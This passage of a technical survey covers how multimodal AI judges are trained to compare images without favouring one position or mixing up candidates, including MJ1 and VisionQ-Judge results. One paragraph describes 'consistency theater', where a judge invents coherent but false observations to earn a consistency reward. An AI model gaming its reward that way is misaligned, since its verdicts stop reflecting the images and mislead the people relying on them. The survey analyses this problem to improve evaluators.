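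| Places the smear in A by mistake and follows its notes | 4 and 8 | 8 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

The first judge gets the consistency reward because it prefers the clean edit both times. The second does not, because it still prefers slot A after the swap. The third gets the reward even though it chose the smeared edit both times. The program relabelled its mistaken note along with everything else, without requiring the model to describe the images again.

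The second judge gets only 0.2 when the clean edit is in slot B, so it averages 0.7 over the two arrangements. The judge that mixes up the images gets 1.2 in both. The reward therefore penalises a fixed preference for one slot more than it penalises consistently mixing up the images.

The correctness reward still favours getting the sides right, as long as the judge does so in some of its 32 attempts. But Kumar and colleagues skip any pair on which all 32 original attempts are wrong, which stops the model from learning only to format its answers well. A judge that mixes up a pair every time therefore gets no correction from it.

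MJ1's check adapts an idea from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to judge written answers. A model earned the consistency reward only if it picked the right answer in both orders, judging each order from scratch. Under that rule, the third judge in the table would earn no consistency reward. The smaller J1 model was right in both orders on 42.0% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult written answers, up from 32.3% before training. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from the consistency reward.

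### MJ1's results

Trained MJ1 averaged 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 items in each of its four parts.

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Text mixed with images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 60.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
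| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

MJ1's average lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about 30 items in 4,000, too few to show that MJ1 is better overall. But it leads by 5.8 points on generated images and 3.2 on edited ones, the two parts closest to comparing two candidate images. It uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

During training, the model chose A about twice as often as B, but with the consistency reward it came to choose them almost equally often. A judge that chooses A and B equally often can still change its choice when the order is swapped, and the paper does not report how often the trained judge does this.

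The researchers also tested whether consistency depends on the images. They gave the untrained model the five-step prompt with the right images, with images from other items, or with a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the right images, lower with the blank square and lowest with the wrong images. Accuracy fell close to chance with both the blank square and the wrong images. They think consistency was lowest with the wrong images because the model describes those images accurately, and these descriptions conflict with claims about a different scene.

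This shows that the untrained model used the images. The same test would have to be run after training to find out whether the trained judge relies on them more or less. The model was also more consistent when given a blank square than when given the wrong images, so a judge can pass some of the checks without any image content.

Kumar and colleagues call this weakness "consistency theater": a judge could invent observations that fit together and reverse correctly without depending on the images. They think it is unlikely, because the model has to write its observations before its verdict. This requirement offers limited protection, since a model that already leans toward A could invent a smear in B to justify choosing A. The correctness reward is a better safeguard, because verdicts based on invented smears would match the labels only about half the time, but it works only if the text alone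 does not reveal which candidate is better.

The paper reports no model trained without the five steps, without the consistency reward, or with only the first training stage, so it does not separate the effects of these components after training. The 18.5-point gain could therefore come largely from the roughly 70,000 training examples, 38,000 of which were image edits.

### Training on deliberate visual errors

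A more direct way to teach a judge to check claims is to train it on claims known to be false. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this for written answers about a single image in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They kept the image unchanged and made two flawed versions of a correct answer. One changed visual details such as a colour or a count, and the other also contained faulty reasoning. The judge earned the full reward for ranking the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second and the one with both errors last.

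Researchers tested judges on pairs in which one answer was correct and the other had a visual error. They also asked each judge directly about the detail in question, to distinguish judges that got the detail wrong from those that got it right but still chose the wrong answer.

| Judge | Wrong verdict, also wrong when asked directly | Wrong verdict, right when asked directly | All wrong verdicts |
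|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the starting model | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| After training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

The judge improved more in cases where it could detect the detail but did not use it in its verdict. However, the test errors were the same kind as the training errors, and the altered answers made less difference on a broader benchmark. There, training on ordinary preferences raised the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454. Training on the same amount of altered data raised it to 0.458, or to 0.476 when the reward covered the full ranking.

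These judges had only one image, so they could not attribute a feature to the wrong candidate. A version for image pairs could paint a defect into one edit and reward the judge for naming the edit that contains it.

### Training on every order

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from computer vision papers that show the outputs of several methods side by side. Each question shows two to four outputs in one composite image, labelled with letters, and asks which is best on a named criterion. The right answer is the output that the original paper's authors claimed was best. That answer is sometimes debatable. On the questions that two independent raters were both willing to decide, one rater chose it 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%.

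Current judges' choices depended heavily on the order of the outputs. Vu and colleagues tested each question with the outputs in every *cyclic order*, produced by repeatedly moving the last output to the front. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same output in every order on 64.7% of questions, GPT-5.3-codex on 51.1% and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B on 20.4%, compared with 13.8% for random answers.

They trained Gemma-4-E4B with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The two responses in each pair differed only in the letter of the image. If the authors claimed that output C had more accurate geometry, the preferred response was "C", followed by a sentence crediting image C with the better geometry. The rejected response gave the same credit to another image. The rejected responses are in effect examples of misattribution, although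 the model may prefer one because it misjudged the geometry, not because it confused the images.

Each training question appeared with its outputs in every cyclic order, and the letters were updated to match. This turned 2,687 questions into 13,394 pairs of responses. The table gives results on 538 questions from papers that the model had not seen in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers naming the last output |
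|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Original order only | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Original and one other order | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Every cyclic order (VisionQ-Judge) | 61.0% | 43.9% |

The last output was correct on 38.8% of questions, so training removed a little over half of the excess. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points when the right answer was elsewhere and by 4.9 when it was last. Training in the original order alone raised accuracy by only 2 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from the extra orders, although they also provided more training pairs. Averaging the untrained model's token scores over all orders raised accuracy by 9.7 points, almost as much as training with the extra orders, but needed 2.8 calls per question.

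Vu and colleagues then moved the outputs by one position while the letters stayed in place. VisionQ-Judge chose the same output as before on 58.2% of questions, up from 36.8% for the untrained model. On 27.5%, down from 53.5%, it chose the same position, which now held a different output. On the rest, it chose a third output. Removing the letters barely changed these results, so the model's bias was toward the position itself.

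Replacing every output with a grey tile tested whether the judge relied on the images or on the accompanying text, which included the figure's caption. Accuracy fell by 19.9 points for VisionQ-Judge and 11.2 points for the untrained model, leaving both at about the 39% expected by chance. VisionQ-Judge's additional accuracy therefore came from the images. It may not have applied the criterion, though, because its accuracy did not fall when it was asked only which output was better overall.

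### Comparing the two methods

Their accuracies are not comparable because the benchmarks differ and VisionQ's questions often have more than two options. The studies also have different strengths.

| | MJ1 | VisionQ-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | The right verdict, and a preference that reverses with the candidates | The right letter in every cyclic order |
| Reasons | Written before the verdict | Written after the letter |
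| Gain in accuracy | 18.5 points | 10.6 points |
| Order test after training | None | 58.2% of answers follow the moved output |
| Blank-image test after training | None | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Comparison of training methods | None | Three versions |

MJ1 provides better evidence that a trained judge can agree with people about edited and generated images, while VisionQ is more informative about whether training can make a judge ignore the order, since it tested the trained judge and varied the number of orders in training. Results from text judges also give some support to VisionQ's simpler method. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a judge with the answers in random order, and the judge remained stable when the order changed. Another judge in that study had an accuracy of 75.8% on one benchmark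 in one order and 29.6% in the other.

A third option is to train the judge to score each image separately. *Think Before You Score* (2026) chose this for its image rewards after finding that pairwise judges, especially small ones, often changed their preference when the images were swapped. A judge that sees one image at a time has no position to favor, but it also cannot compare a faint difference directly.

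### Does order invariance cure left-right confusion?

Order invariance alone cannot correct a systematic left-right confusion. A judge that always names the opposite side would receive MJ1's consistency reward on every pair and lose only the correctness reward. VisionQ-Judge's training would penalise it in every order, since each order comes with a right answer.

In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for consistent answers, whether or not they are correct. They asked true-or-false questions about single pictures, such as whether one object was to the left of another. They then mirrored the picture, swapped the objects in the question or replaced "left" with "right". Each change reverses the correct answer, so the model earned the reward if its answer reversed. A model that always confused left and right would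 earn the reward every time, because its wrong answers would also reverse.

Even so, accuracy rose almost as much as with labels. The figures are averages over questions about left and right, depth, size and distance.

| Model | Before training | Consistency reward only | Reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |

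A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each version of a question, independently. Its two answers are consistent and right with probability p², and consistent and wrong with probability (1 − p)². The share of rewarded pairs that are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This is 75% for p = 0.634, so the reward mostly reinforces right answers, but only 16% for p = 0.3, where the reward mostly reinforces mistakes. Training for consistency should reduce occasional mix-ups but entrench those that happen more than half of the time. For example, a judge that usually attributes faint smears to the wrong edit would do so more often after becoming more consistent.

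Training on correct answers prevents this, but only if the labels are reliable. When Uscidda and colleagues trained on all four kinds of question together, clean labels gave 86.5% accuracy and consistency alone gave 83.8%. When a random 20% of the labels were reversed, training on labels gave 82.6%. People often disagree about which image is better, so a consistency reward may be a useful addition to human labels, but it cannot replace them for correcting the judge's systematic errors.

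Neither MJ1 nor VisionQ-Judge has a published count of misattributions before and after training. If the labels are right, MJ1's accuracy means that misattributions decided at most 21.9% of its verdicts on edits, compared with at most 40.5% for the untrained model. But that drop could come entirely from the trained model noticing more defects. A tester could find out by running the known-answer control, described in the section on testing, on both models.
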